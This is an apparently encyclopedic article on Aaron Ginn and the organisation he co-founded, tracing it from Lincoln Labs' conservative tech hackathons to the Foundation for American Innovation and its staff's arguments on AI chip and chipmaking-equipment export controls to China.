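# Aaron Ginn, Lincoln Network and the Foundation for American Innovation

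## How Lincoln Labs set out to connect Silicon Valley and the right

Aaron Ginn is an American technology entrepreneur who in 2013 co-founded Lincoln Labs, a group that tried to bring conservative and libertarian technologists into politics. Lincoln Labs later became Lincoln Network and then, in April 2023, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a Washington think tank with a large programme on artificial intelligence and national security. Ginn now runs the company Hydra Host and argues for selling American AI chips abroad, including to China. FAI's leading AI policy staff oppose sales to China. In 2013 the founders were concerned with a much smaller problem, which was that Republican campaigns had bad software and few people in Silicon Valley wanted to help them improve it.

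Ginn's trade was "growth hacking". Chen (2012), in *Growth Hacker is the new VP Marketing*, described a growth hacker as a cross between a marketer and a coder who looks for customers by running experiments, such as showing two versions of a page to different visitors and keeping the one that does better, or tuning emails, and who measures all of it. According to Autopilot's *Aaron Ginn is Growth Hacking Silicon Valley and Washington DC* (2017), Ginn learned this at a start-up that was three months from closing, and the company went on to raise two rounds of funding within nine months. In 2012 he wrote an early explanation of growth hacking, a six-part series for the technology news site TechCrunch. Autopilot overstated his role when it credited the series with giving the movement its name, since the same profile credits Sean Ellis with coining the term.

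He became head of growth at StumbleUpon, a service that recommended web pages, in 2012, and joined the online clothing retailer Everlane as growth product manager in 2014. He also worked on Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign, though accounts of his role differ. Personal Democracy Forum's speaker biography, *Aaron Ginn*, says he led growth for the campaign. Rott (2013), reporting for public radio, placed him on its digital team, and HuffPost's *Silicon Valley Conservatives Plan A Netroots For The Right* said he spent several months there.

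### The lesson of 2012

The Romney campaign had an election-day app called Project Orca. Volunteers at polling stations were supposed to use it to report low turnout, so that campaign workers could phone voters in those precincts and urge them to vote, but it kept crashing. Kopytoff (2014), in *Silicon Valley's conservatives try to up their game*, blamed poor design and too little testing. Barack Obama's systems had an excellent reputation. Musiker and Emslie (2014), in *Rise of the 'Conservatarian' Hits S.F. this Weekend*, quoted the statistician Nate Silver, who said the gap should surprise nobody because Democrats had the support of 80 or 90 percent of the best people in information technology. Harmeet Dhillon, then vice-chair of the California Republican Party, conceded to them that Obama's campaign had done better.

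Ginn drew a different lesson, telling Kopytoff that Romney had plenty of smart people but that those in charge did not know how to build a product or manage engineers. Silver's view implied that Republicans needed more technologists, while Ginn's implied that more technologists would achieve little until campaign managers learned how to use them. Lincoln Labs worked on both problems but talked most about recruiting.

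Recruiting was hard partly because sympathetic engineers kept quiet. Rott had to interview Ginn in a park in June 2013 because some of Ginn's co-workers did not want their workplace associated with a conservative event. A few days earlier, employees at one start-up had fought over a plan to hold a "Liberty Hackathon" in its offices with money from the network of Charles and David Koch, the industrialist brothers who financed libertarian and conservative causes (Salon, 2013).

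Ginn's co-founder Garrett Johnson told HuffPost that the two of them knew there were others like them in the industry but no meet-up group existed, so they created one. Johnson worked at a start-up called SendHub. Before that, according to Roller (2014), in *What Exactly Is a 'Conservatarian'?*, he had worked for Governor Jeb Bush of Florida and Senator Richard Lugar of Indiana. The third founder, Chris Abrams, was a software engineer at StumbleUpon. Some accounts leave Abrams out, including HuffPost's, which described Ginn and Johnson running the group in their spare time. But he signed the founders' 2014 article, and the tax records in ProPublica's *The Foundation For American Innovation* list him as a director from 2016 to 2018.

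In *Republican Reboot*, published in the Republican magazine *Ripon Forum*, Ginn, Abrams and Johnson wrote that they founded Lincoln Labs in 2013. The Foundation for American Innovation now gives the year as 2014. The founders are right about when the work began, because a notice on the events site Meetup advertised a hackathon on 21 and 22 June 2013 by "a new organization, Lincoln Labs". The 2014 date almost certainly refers to the corporation, which was formed that year according to Lincoln Network's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022.

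### Hackathons, then a conference

The founders first had to find people, and by 2014 they claimed to have a national database of over 3,000 "conservatarian" technologists. They did not explain who qualified for the list, so the number measures reach at most. It may count someone who attended a single event the same as someone ready to build software for a Senate race.

"Conservatarian" combines "conservative" and "libertarian", and the founders did not define it precisely. When Roller asked Johnson what it meant, he replied that working out the ideology was not his full-time focus. David Boaz, executive vice president of the Cato Institute, a leading libertarian think tank, had never heard the word. He also doubted that the idea was very new, since libertarians had been around the technology industry for thirty or forty years.

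Lincoln Labs then held hackathons, where programmers build prototype software over a day or two. The one in June 2013 was almost certainly the Liberty Hackathon that Rott covered. Ginn told him the organisers were giving engineers the same data that politicians and campaign managers see every day, and asking how they would spread a message about, for example, immigration reform or protecting personal information from the National Security Agency (NSA). In the Meetup notice, a member of an open-source finance group who had read about the event in the *San Francisco Chronicle* passed on the invitation, but warned that the organisers were Romney Republicans and that anyone who found such politics offensive might want to skip it.

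Lincoln Labs held more hackathons that year in Miami, Chicago and at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington. Roller listed online voting, language learning in schools, city planning and government transparency among the problems participants worked on. Hardly any of these are partisan, which probably helped, since an engineer could spend a weekend on city planning without joining a campaign.

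In July 2014 the group held its first large conference, Reboot, over three days in San Francisco. Johnson said the closest comparison was Netroots Nation, one of the conferences where progressives had been courting digital activists since 2006. The advertised keynote speakers were Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Republican Conference. Hackathon teams had 24 hours to build technology for a real-world problem and competed for a $10,000 prize. The judges included venture investors and Katie Biber, former general counsel to the Romney campaign. Kopytoff put attendance at around 200, many of them panellists, sponsors and journalists, with about 60 more in the hackathon.

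The announcement in The Kurzweil Library's *Reboot* (2014) promised campaigns a competitive edge, demonstrations by technology companies and introductions to technical talent. Technologists could hope for campaign work, or for political and government clients if they were starting a company. They also got to meet each other. Ginn told Kopytoff that getting a couple of hundred conservatives into one room in San Francisco to talk about technology was a victory in itself. "No one thought these people existed," he said.

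Lincoln Labs promoted small government and better use of software. In *Ripon Forum* the founders called Social Security and Medicare inefficient and rife with waste, and argued that technology could make some government programmes cheaper and more effective. They complained that conservative and libertarian causes had been slow to adopt technology. They praised people in the technology sector as unusually optimistic and said they break problems down and fix them, often simply.

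The founders did not address the tension between modernising public programmes and shrinking them. An engineer who makes Medicare run well also makes it harder to cut. Paul's speech at Reboot favoured less government. He wanted to throw out the rules that protected taxi owners from Uber, and to have public school students take online courses from Khan Academy. Ginn expressed a similar view in *Aaron Ginn on the 2014 Reboot Conference and Conservatarian Millennials*, his interview with Gillespie for the libertarian magazine *Reason*. He said that people felt less free than ever, and that people in technology were starting to admit they might not want government in every part of their lives.

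Neither the founders' article nor the published extracts from the interview discuss AI policy. The pressing technology issue then was surveillance, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA. Lincoln Labs held a follow-up event called Reboot Congress in February 2015. P2016's *Lincoln Labs' Reboot Congress* (2015) recorded an agenda of bulk data collection, net neutrality, and patent and immigration reform. In 2016, AI came up as a campaign tool. Microsoft's *Reboot Conference* described a company speaker telling that year's audience how large political organisations were using machine learning.

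### Koch money and an awkward line-up

Most of Lincoln Labs' early funding came from Generation Opportunity, a group in the Koch political network that courted young voters. Google and Microsoft also sponsored the 2014 conference. Kopytoff attributed their sponsorship to a need for allies in both parties when regulation came up.

Koch support went beyond that event. The Charles Koch Foundation's tax return for the year, *CKF 2014*, lists a $180,000 grant to Lincoln Labs Action, Inc., dated 12 November 2014, for an "education and networking event". The timing fits Reboot Congress, though the foundation did not name the event. By comparison, the nonprofit that is now FAI had total revenue of $566,305 in 2015, according to ProPublica's records.

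The harshest criticism came from Ames (2014), whose *Homophobia, racism and the Kochs* appeared on the technology news site Pando. He claimed that the Kochs sponsored the entire conference, but Google and Microsoft were also sponsors. His criticism of the speakers was stronger. Lincoln Labs was presenting McMorris Rodgers to a Bay Area audience in the name of liberty. By Ames's account, she had co-written a bill against same-sex marriage as a state legislator, and in Congress had co-sponsored a constitutional amendment to ban it and voted against workplace protections for gay people.

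Ames thought the organisers were taking advantage of two meanings of "libertarianism". In Silicon Valley, he argued, it meant an optimistic and half-understood dislike of bureaucracy, while the Koch version descended from the business campaign against the New Deal. Much of the rest of his piece is about what *Reason* published on South Africa in the 1970s and 1980s, which has little to do with Lincoln Labs except that Gillespie was on the programme.

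Lincoln Labs' founders promoted fiscal conservatism and small government and largely avoided social issues. Johnson insisted to Roller that Reboot was a technology conference, not a political one, and said that people in Silicon Valley settle arguments with data as far as possible.

That rule is sensible for a hackathon, but it offers much less protection to a conference with a member of the House Republican leadership as a keynote speaker. Anyone could look up her votes, and no dataset settles a disagreement about same-sex marriage. The subject was also hard to avoid in the Valley that year. Brendan Eich had just stepped down as chief executive of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, after a backlash over his donation to the campaign against same-sex marriage in California. The Washington Examiner's *How Conservatives Survive in Silicon Valley* later cited his departure as proof that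 conservatives there needed a group like this one. Some members were evangelical social conservatives, and others cared only about the size of government. Kopytoff reported that when the question of how to bridge the two came up at Reboot, no one had a clear answer.

### What came of it

Johnson had promised HuffPost that the hackathon would produce real software for real problems. Kopytoff, writing two months afterwards, named no winning project and no campaign that had adopted one. Ginn told him that Republican technology had "improved tremendously", but credited the party's own spending and hiring. He said only "We'll see" about whether the technology would win elections.

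The later record is a bit better. At Reboot Congress, the organisers matched developers and designers with congressional staff to sketch solutions at a whiteboard. That summer's Reboot offered similar sessions, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Lincoln Labs Reboot 2015 Conference* (2015). Paul also kept up the connection. Pacific Standard's *Why San Francisco Needs Rand Paul* described him speaking at an event Lincoln Labs co-organised, shortly after he announced a presidential campaign office in San Francisco.

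In 2016 the audience at Reboot voted to give a $25,000 prize to Seamus Kraft of the OpenGov Foundation. He was promoting a Congressional Digital Service, a technology team for Congress modelled on the US Digital Service. The prize supported a specific project, although Microsoft noted that the work was only beginning. Microsoft also put the crowd at about 150, so the conference had not obviously grown in two years.

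"Deployed", which lent coders' spare time to conservative organisations, was the scheme that best fitted the original problem. Ginn told the Washington Examiner that a conservative engineer at Google, for example, would probably never take a job at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, for fear of harming his career. Through Deployed, he could help Heritage at night. The scheme worked around the need for secrecy that had led Ginn and Rott to a park in 2013, and it gave campaigners and think tanks access to technical skill. The Examiner did not report how many coders or organisations took part.

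Some of the personal ties lasted. Biber, the hackathon judge, was on the organisation's board by 2021. Kmele Foster, listed as a 2014 speaker in Reason's *Get Rebooted in SF, July 18-19, with Rand Paul, Nick Gillespie*, was on the board by 2023.

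## How the network became a policy institute

Lincoln Labs, soon renamed Lincoln Network, spent its first years on events and published research only occasionally. It created a formal policy team in July 2018, when it hired its first head of policy, according to Lincoln Network's *Lincoln’s 2018 funding breakdown and commitment to independence* (2019). Two more policy staff joined in March 2019. By the middle of 2020 it had seven policy and programming staff, according to Lincoln Network's *Lincoln’s 2019 funding breakdown and commitment to independence* (2020).

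Lincoln's head of policy was Zach Graves. He had worked at Cato and then founded the technology programme at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, according to *Zach Graves*, his conference biography on Sched.

Lincoln's events probably led it to become a policy institute, though nobody there published a full explanation of the change. It was holding about one policy panel a month and longer conferences in San Francisco and Washington, so it knew both engineers and congressional staff. In 2019, Johnson described its speciality as "translating between groups that don't speak the same language". Lincoln could also do this in policy briefs, and Congress was starting to want briefs on technology companies.

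Lincoln's spending also shifted away from events. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2019 divided all programme spending between panels ($402,606) and conferences ($939,417). The 2022 return listed $1.73 million for policy, $1.03 million for a software studio, $365,000 for events and $313,000 for fellowships. Events thus fell from all of the reported programme spending to about a tenth of it in three years. The real shift was smaller, because the 2019 payroll already included Graves, a head of product and a software engineer, whose work must have been counted under panels or conferences. The 2022 policy figure also includes $364,685 that Lincoln passed on to two other policy groups, the Institute for Progress and the Federation of American Scientists.

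### The policy team and its China work

In October 2019 Lincoln Network (2019) announced that Dan Lips would fill a new post, director of cyber and national security policy, and report to Graves. Lips came from the Internet Security Alliance, where he handled policy and government affairs. Before that he worked for the Senate homeland security committee from 2011 to 2019, and earlier as an FBI analyst.

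Lincoln Network soon began working on China, which the announcement had not mentioned. Its account of 2020 listed research on China's "sharp power" in technology, meaning influence through pressure and manipulation. In January 2021 Lips published an article urging the Biden administration to answer China's "semiconductor challenge", and Lincoln held a panel on the same subject, covering federal research money and trade controls to keep technology from reaching China. The organisation added "American" to its name more than two years later.

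But China was one subject among many. Lincoln Network's *Lincoln Policy Team Activities for Q1* (2021), a newsletter by Graves, listed sixteen shorter articles from that quarter. Lips wrote nine of them. Four had China or Beijing in the title, and the rest covered subjects including the Senate filibuster, 5G networks, police reform and the security fence around the Capitol. The team also sent six letters to committees and agencies, and Graves submitted testimony asking Congress to spend more on its own staff and expertise.

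The effects of this are harder to establish. In one of the better cases, Lincoln had recommended for several years that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, estimate how much the government would save by adopting GAO's outstanding recommendations. Congress asked for the estimate in December 2022, and GAO put the savings at $92 billion to $182 billion, as Graves recounted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Activities Update, Q2 2023* (2023). Graves did not show that Congress acted because of Lincoln's recommendation.

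### An example: interoperability

Interoperability is the ability of separate systems to exchange information and use it. It lets customers of one phone company call customers of another. Social networks offered much less of it. In Lincoln Network's *The Promise and Perils of Interoperability* (2021), Graves argued that more interoperability could achieve some of what politicians wanted from regulation.

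Graves wrote that both parties wanted to act against the large platforms, but for different reasons. Republicans complained of bias against conservatives, while Democrats complained of harmful content and economic power. He connected these grievances to centralisation. When a few companies host most public conversation, anyone who wants to suppress speech has only those few to pressure, and a person banned by one of them has few other places to go. If users could switch easily and keep their contacts, a ban would matter less and a new competitor would have a better chance. That would weaken the case for government rules on speech or for breaking up the companies.

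As modest first steps, he proposed that users be able to take their posts and connections to a rival platform, and that platforms open their interfaces so that messages can pass between them. He also wanted the law to allow "adversarial interoperability", in which a newcomer makes its product work with an established one without asking permission. Before going further, he wrote, Congress should consult technical bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

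Graves took the objections seriously. Apple's tight control of its hardware and software helps make its products reliable and secure. A government mandate can lock in today's technology, weaken privacy or even favour the largest companies. Perfect compatibility might also leave products with nothing to distinguish them.

Graves was vaguer about who would make the platforms comply. He thought private solutions were often preferable and pointed to a joint project by Apple, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Twitter to let users move their data. But a dominant platform has little reason to make leaving easy. Moving a user's "connections" also means moving information about other people, who may not have agreed to it. So even the modest version probably needs a regulator, or at least a privacy rule, and he proposed neither.

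The subject suited Lincoln's role as a go-between. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, advertised a Lincoln panel at which its executive director joined Graves and speakers from Mozilla and the consumer group Public Knowledge (EFF, 2020). None of these three organisations is conservative. Two months later, in *Lincoln Shorts Episode 1*, a Lincoln podcast, Roberts and Doctorow (2020) discussed a legal defence for makers of compatible products as the upper limit of regulation.

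### The studio

Lincoln Studio, later called Labs, built software with money from donors who wanted a particular policy or social problem solved. Unlike the hackathons, which had produced prototypes in a weekend, the studio had paid engineers who could keep a product running.

By 2023 its main product was Schoolahoop, which helps parents compare schools and find ones that accept their children's scholarships. Graves reported that user growth had risen by more than 1,600 percent that year but did not say how many users there were, so the figure is hard to interpret. Project Nickel shows what public schools spend. BIPBounty collects tax-deductible donations to reward people who find bugs in proposed changes to Bitcoin, and had raised a little over 1.31 bitcoin. The two education products fit the donors' interest in school choice and public spending but have little to do with the campaign software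 that had worried the founders in 2012.

Lincoln wholly owned Deployed, Inc., a consulting company that shares its name with an earlier scheme in which conservative engineers worked for sympathetic groups in their spare time. Lincoln listed the company in its accounts at $250,000, but the company's income in 2022 was only $19,271.

### The 2021 handover

In Lincoln Network's *A Letter from Lincoln's Founders Announcing the New Leadership Team*, dated 12 December 2021, Johnson announced that he would step down as executive director and chair the board, where Ginn would join him. Graves became executive director, and Grace Meyer moved from head of development to chief operating officer. Lips soon took over as head of policy.

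The founders were leaving to start a venture-backed technology company. Johnson did not name it, but he called it "mission-aligned" and said it built on their eight years at Lincoln. It was almost certainly Hydra Host, which Ginn co-founded and now runs.

Johnson also listed three issues he thought Graves would face. One was America's part in resisting "technology-enabled totalitarianism", with China as his example. He also named free expression online and new internet technologies that might return power to individuals, but did not mention AI.

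He wrote that Lincoln had never been stronger financially, which was true at the time. Revenue rose by about 75 percent in 2021, to $4.38 million. In Graves's first year, revenue fell to $3.93 million while spending grew, and Lincoln ran a deficit of $414,370.

### The new name

Lincoln Network became the Foundation for American Innovation on 25 April 2023. Graves and Johnson (2023) explained the new name word by word in *Lincoln Network Becomes the Foundation for American Innovation*.

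The organisation replaced "Network" with "Foundation" because it no longer existed mainly to introduce Washington and Silicon Valley to each other. With its research and software teams, they wrote, it had become a hub for people trying to make technology work for the country. "Foundation" is a little misleading, since foundations usually give money away and FAI mostly raises it, but the spending figures support their reason for dropping "Network".

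They chose "American" in response to "rising digital authoritarianism abroad" and to pessimism at home about technology and the country itself. They meant "Innovation" to cover policy and government as well as technology, and tied it to a willingness to challenge stagnant industries and old orthodoxies. They named competition between the United States and China as a continuing research subject, alongside government modernisation and breakthrough technologies.

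Graves had given almost the same explanation a day earlier in *FAI's 2022 Annual Report* (2023). Ginn signed neither text. In May three people joined the board, including Michael Kratsios, a former chief technology officer of the United States. The organisation listed a San Francisco mailing address on its tax return for 2022 and an office in Washington on its return for 2024.

### Ginn's formal role

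The tax records that ProPublica publishes give Ginn's position and pay for each year from 2016.

| Year | Total revenue | Ginn's position and pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $0.89 million | President; $58,356, plus $29,728 from related organisations |
| 2017 | $1.68 million | President; $143,451 |
| 2018 | $2.84 million | President; $182,014 |
| 2019 | $2.57 million | Not listed |
| 2020 | $2.51 million | Non-voting board member; $270,720 from related organisations |
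| 2021 | $4.38 million | Non-voting board member; $270,651 from related organisations |
| 2022 | $3.93 million | Board member; unpaid |
| 2023 | $3.68 million | Board member; unpaid |
| 2024 | $5.15 million | Board member; unpaid |

Ginn therefore already had a seat of some kind when Johnson announced that he would join the board. He probably gained a vote, because the 2022 return lists ten voting members and names ten people on the board, including him. He and Johnson each gave the organisation about five hours a week that year, while the other board members gave two. The records do not show why he was absent in 2019 or which related organisation paid him in 2020 and 2021. Deployed, Inc. is the only related organisation listed on the 2022 return, so it may have paid him.

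Ginn left the board between March 2025, when FAI's website still listed him as a member, and February 2026, when FAI's profile of him called him a former member. The profile does not say when he left. Civic Intelligence's *Lincoln Network Inc* reproduces the latest return, which shows Ginn as one of thirteen voting members. Graves signed the return in November 2025, but it covers only 2024, so it does not narrow the date. None of these sources gives FAI's reason for his departure.

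Few decisions from these years are attributed to Ginn. Johnson welcomed Lips to the staff, announced the handover and signed the renaming with Graves. Graves ran the policy team and wrote the interoperability proposal. Ginn was president when Lincoln created the policy team in 2018, so he very likely had a say in it, but neither he nor Johnson has described Ginn's role. The only step Johnson directly attributes to Ginn in his letter is starting the new company with Johnson.

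### Who paid for it

Revenue grew about ninefold between 2015 and 2024, and nearly all of it came from donations. Lincoln depended heavily on the Koch network early on, but by 2018 no single funder supplied more than a tenth of its $2.4 million budget. Foundations gave 75 percent, individuals 16 percent and companies 9 percent. The main supporters included the Charles Koch Foundation, the conservative Searle Freedom Trust and Bradley Foundation, and two foundations outside the conservative movement, Knight and Hewlett. InfluenceWatch also found tax filings that list grants for 2016 to 2019 from DonorsTrust, which passes on money from conservative and libertarian donors.

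Google and Facebook supplied about 1 percent of Lincoln's funding in 2018, mostly by sponsoring events. Lincoln said it wanted to avoid a perceived conflict of interest as it took up the argument over bias against conservatives. The corporate share was 7 percent in 2019, and Lincoln expected a similar mix in 2020, but that year the share rose to 27 percent. Lincoln correctly described its 2020 funding as coming primarily from foundations, which supplied 56 percent, but it did not name the companies behind the increase.

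The board adopted a rule on foreign money in July 2022, while Ginn was a member. Lincoln Network's *Aligning Our Funding with American Values* (2022) named TikTok and Huawei as examples of the problem. The rule barred gifts from the governments, companies and citizens of countries that the Economist Intelligence Unit rates as authoritarian or "hybrid" regimes, unless the board voted for an exception and disclosed it. An older policy already ruled out direct government funding. The current version, in Foundation for American Innovation's *About*, bars gifts from all foreign governments but otherwise covers only six countries that the United States lists as adversaries, including China and Russia. A private company from Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, both of which the Unit rates as authoritarian, would have needed an exception in 2022, but the current version does not clearly bar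 its gifts.

Several conservative funders have stayed. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) thanks Bradley, Searle and the Koch-linked Stand Together Trust on its donor page. Newer supporters include Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund work on catastrophic risks from AI. In 2025, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation awarded FAI $1.7 million over two years for a project on the future of the federal government. The total is about a sixth of FAI's 2024 revenue.

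FAI's corporate supporters and event sponsors have included Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. FAI lists them without amounts or dates, so any of them may have sponsored one event or given large sums for years.

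## What FAI does on AI and national security

FAI tries to influence AI policy through several channels. Its newsletter on the first months of 2026 lists papers on the power grid and data-centre security, comments to federal agencies, testimony in Wisconsin on siting data centres, and a brief in a federal lawsuit (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026). In March 2026, FAI launched a sister organisation, FAI Action, to work on energy and AI policy. As a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, FAI Action can lobby without the limits US tax law places on charities.

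FAI also runs the Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, an eight-week, part-time programme for conservative policy professionals in Washington. The second group had 20 fellows from think tanks, government, industry and academia, who heard experts speak on subjects from compute governance to AI's social effects. With the Center for a New American Security and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, FAI also organises a network of almost 40 people from Congress, the executive branch, think tanks and industry, who meet at off-the-record dinners and travel to San Francisco. Unlike Lincoln Labs, which wanted to bring engineers into politics, these programmes mostly teach people already in politics about the technology.

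### Dean Ball's route through the White House

FAI's staff also move in and out of government, and Dean Ball is the clearest example. He worked with FAI before becoming a senior policy adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He returned to FAI as a senior fellow in August 2025, a few weeks after the White House published its AI Action Plan. FAI's *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025) credited him with "a key role" in drafting the plan, while Ball told Congress that he had helped to draft it.

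The plan has since helped FAI's staff ask Republicans for tighter controls, because they can cite a Republican administration's own policy, which one of them helped to write. Ball quoted the plan's passage on chipmaking equipment when he testified to a House subcommittee that November. Samuel Hammond, FAI's AI policy director, signed a letter to House leaders in August 2026 that quoted the plan's passage on denying computing power to adversaries.

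But the plan did not bind the administration. It called for denying advanced AI compute to foreign adversaries, yet the month it was published, the administration decided to let Nvidia resume selling the H20 chip to China. Five months later, President Trump approved sales of a much more powerful chip.

### Why chips give Washington leverage

Training and running large AI models takes a huge number of simultaneous calculations, and the chips that do this well are scarce. Only a few companies can make them, and they need specialised memory that is also in short supply, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A government can, at least in principle, stop a shipment of chips at the border, while research ideas can cross it by email.

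The United States and its allies hold most of the supply chain. American Compass, a conservative think tank that campaigns for tighter controls, said in *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* that three American companies had over 75 percent of advanced chip design and that Taiwan's TSMC made 80 to 90 percent of the most advanced chips. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. It expected the gap in computing power to be even wider.

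The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the chip export controls. Exporters need a licence from it to send chips above certain performance limits to certain countries. BIS also sets the standard for judging applications. Under a "presumption of denial", it refuses a licence unless the applicant gives it a strong reason to grant one. Under "case-by-case review", officials weigh each sale on its merits. The government can therefore loosen the policy a great deal without removing the licence requirement.

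Exporters and buyers have found ways around the rules. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall within the performance limits. A Chinese company could buy chips through a subsidiary in a third country, so in November 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever they receive the chips. BIS had to remind exporters of this in May 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explained. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* described another gap, which was that a Chinese company could rent time on chips in someone else's data centre abroad.

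### The rules since 2022

| Date | Change in US policy |
|---|---|
| 2022 | The Biden administration requires licences to send certain advanced chips to China |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration blocks sales of the H20 |
| July 2025 | It reverses the H20 decision |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and its rival AMD agree to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales in China |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States |
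| January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review |
| November 2026 | BIS extends licensing to chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies |

The January rule required exporters to certify that enough chips remained available in the United States, have the chips tested there by a third party, and check their customers, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The official text in the Federal Register (2026) also required applicants to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

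BIS announced the remote-access rule on 16 November 2026. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies in restricted countries. It takes effect after 90 days, in mid-February 2027. The announcement followed a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported suspicions that Megaspeed had sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

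### Hammond's case for keeping the chips

Hammond, then FAI's chief economist, argued against H20 sales in an interview with the technology talk show TBPN on 8 April 2025, shortly before the administration blocked them. According to TBPN Digest's summary of the interview, *Foundation for American Innovation economist Samuel Hammond* (2025), he thought AI mattered more than almost any other policy question and that hardware was America's only structural advantage in it.

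His argument depends on electricity as much as on chips, because data centres need a great deal of power. Hammond said China had added 446 gigawatts of capacity in the previous year, while the United States had added no net capacity. If both countries could buy the same chips, China could probably put them to use faster. A country with plenty of power and few chips is then held back mainly by its shortage of chips, and selling it more removes that constraint.

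Hammond was particularly worried about the H20 because it is good at inference, which means running a finished model rather than training a new one. Reasoning models do long calculations before they answer, which makes inference chips more valuable. Nvidia had about $16 billion of H20 orders waiting. Hammond pointed out that the head of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had called hardware its biggest bottleneck. In a statement quoted in AI Frontiers' *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America’s AI Edge*, he warned that "America's leadership in AI will begin to evaporate" if the sales went ahead.

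This argument is good as long as China cannot make enough chips of its own. Nvidia replies that restrictions only speed up Chinese chipmaking. If Nvidia is right, the United States gives up sales and influence for a fairly short delay. Chatham House (2026), the British foreign-policy institute, published a different objection, that chip controls alone would largely fail, partly because of smuggling and partly because AI has outgrown a policy centred on hardware.

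Smuggling does happen. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). But this is a weaker objection to Hammond than it looks, because smuggling shows both that enforcement is poor and that Chinese buyers still want American chips badly enough to break the law.

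### Ball's case on the machines that make chips

If China's way out is to make its own chips, it needs the machines to do so. *Export Control Loopholes*, Ball's November 2025 testimony (Ball 2025), addresses whether China can get them. Ball spoke for himself and said that his views were not FAI's official position.

Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to keep these machines out of China. Ball called this decision wise but said the controls on the previous generation of machines, which use deep ultraviolet light, had large gaps.

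These older machines can print ordinary chips for cars and appliances, as well as chips close to the cutting edge. The Dutch government allowed ASML to sell some of them to certain Chinese companies for making ordinary chips. Once the machines were in China, Ball said, companies stockpiled them or moved them to more advanced production. He told the subcommittee that China depended on these machines to make all its advanced AI chips, including Huawei's, and the memory used with those chips.

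His second complaint was that American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA could not sell many of their tools to China, while Tokyo Electron of Japan could sell tools that did the same job. Foreign competitors' sales in China had jumped after the American controls, so American companies were losing revenue and China was getting the equipment anyway. Ball gave no figures for the jump. Some of it may have come from Chinese companies buying early because they expected tighter rules, though the mismatch would be a problem either way. He also wanted controls on components, since Chinese companies could use them to build their own machines.

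Ball said Washington should try diplomacy first. If that did not work soon, it should use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to foreign goods that contain American technology or are made directly with it. This would let the United States restrict what Dutch or Japanese companies sell to China, and the allies would probably resent it.

Ball was more guarded than Hammond about selling chips. He noted the "vigorous debate" over chip controls and set it aside. He acknowledged that the controls could cause Nvidia and AMD to lose the worldwide base of developers and software that their lead depends on. Aaron Ginn makes that risk central to his own argument, while Ball saw it as one of the tradeoffs in a policy whose worst gaps were elsewhere.

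### Three bills and a defence bill

Hammond's letter of 27 August 2026 combined the chip and equipment arguments. He, Chris Griswold of American Compass and Steve Chartan of Heritage Action, a conservative lobbying group, asked the Republican leaders of the House to include three export-control bills in the annual defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026) reproduces the letter under a note in which Hammond writes "I signed". The letter is closer to an institutional position than Ball's testimony, since Hammond signed with his FAI title and FAI published it without a disclaimer, but it still came from one of FAI's directors.

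The signatories wrote that advanced chips help China's armed forces as well as its economy. They cited reports that a Chinese company had trained the model Kimi K3 on restricted Nvidia chips, at least partly inside China. They also argued that legal sales to China worsened the chip shortage for American and allied buyers. This last argument is weaker now, because Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 under licence in China by December, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. It would become stronger again if those sales resumed while chips were scarce.

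All three bills had passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by wide margins. Negotiators then changed them for the defence bill:

- **AI OVERWATCH Act** (42–2 in committee). The letter described a bill that would write the existing limits on the most advanced chips into law and allow sales of other advanced chips only if they did not help an adversary's military or reduce American supply. The negotiated version would ban sales of chips at the level of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also cover remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
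- **Chip Security Act** (42–0). The committee's version would require technology that verifies where advanced chips are. The negotiated version would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for chips shipped abroad.
- **MATCH Act** (36–8). This deals with the problem Ball described. It would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their controls into line. Negotiators softened an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China, so that companies would need American permission instead.

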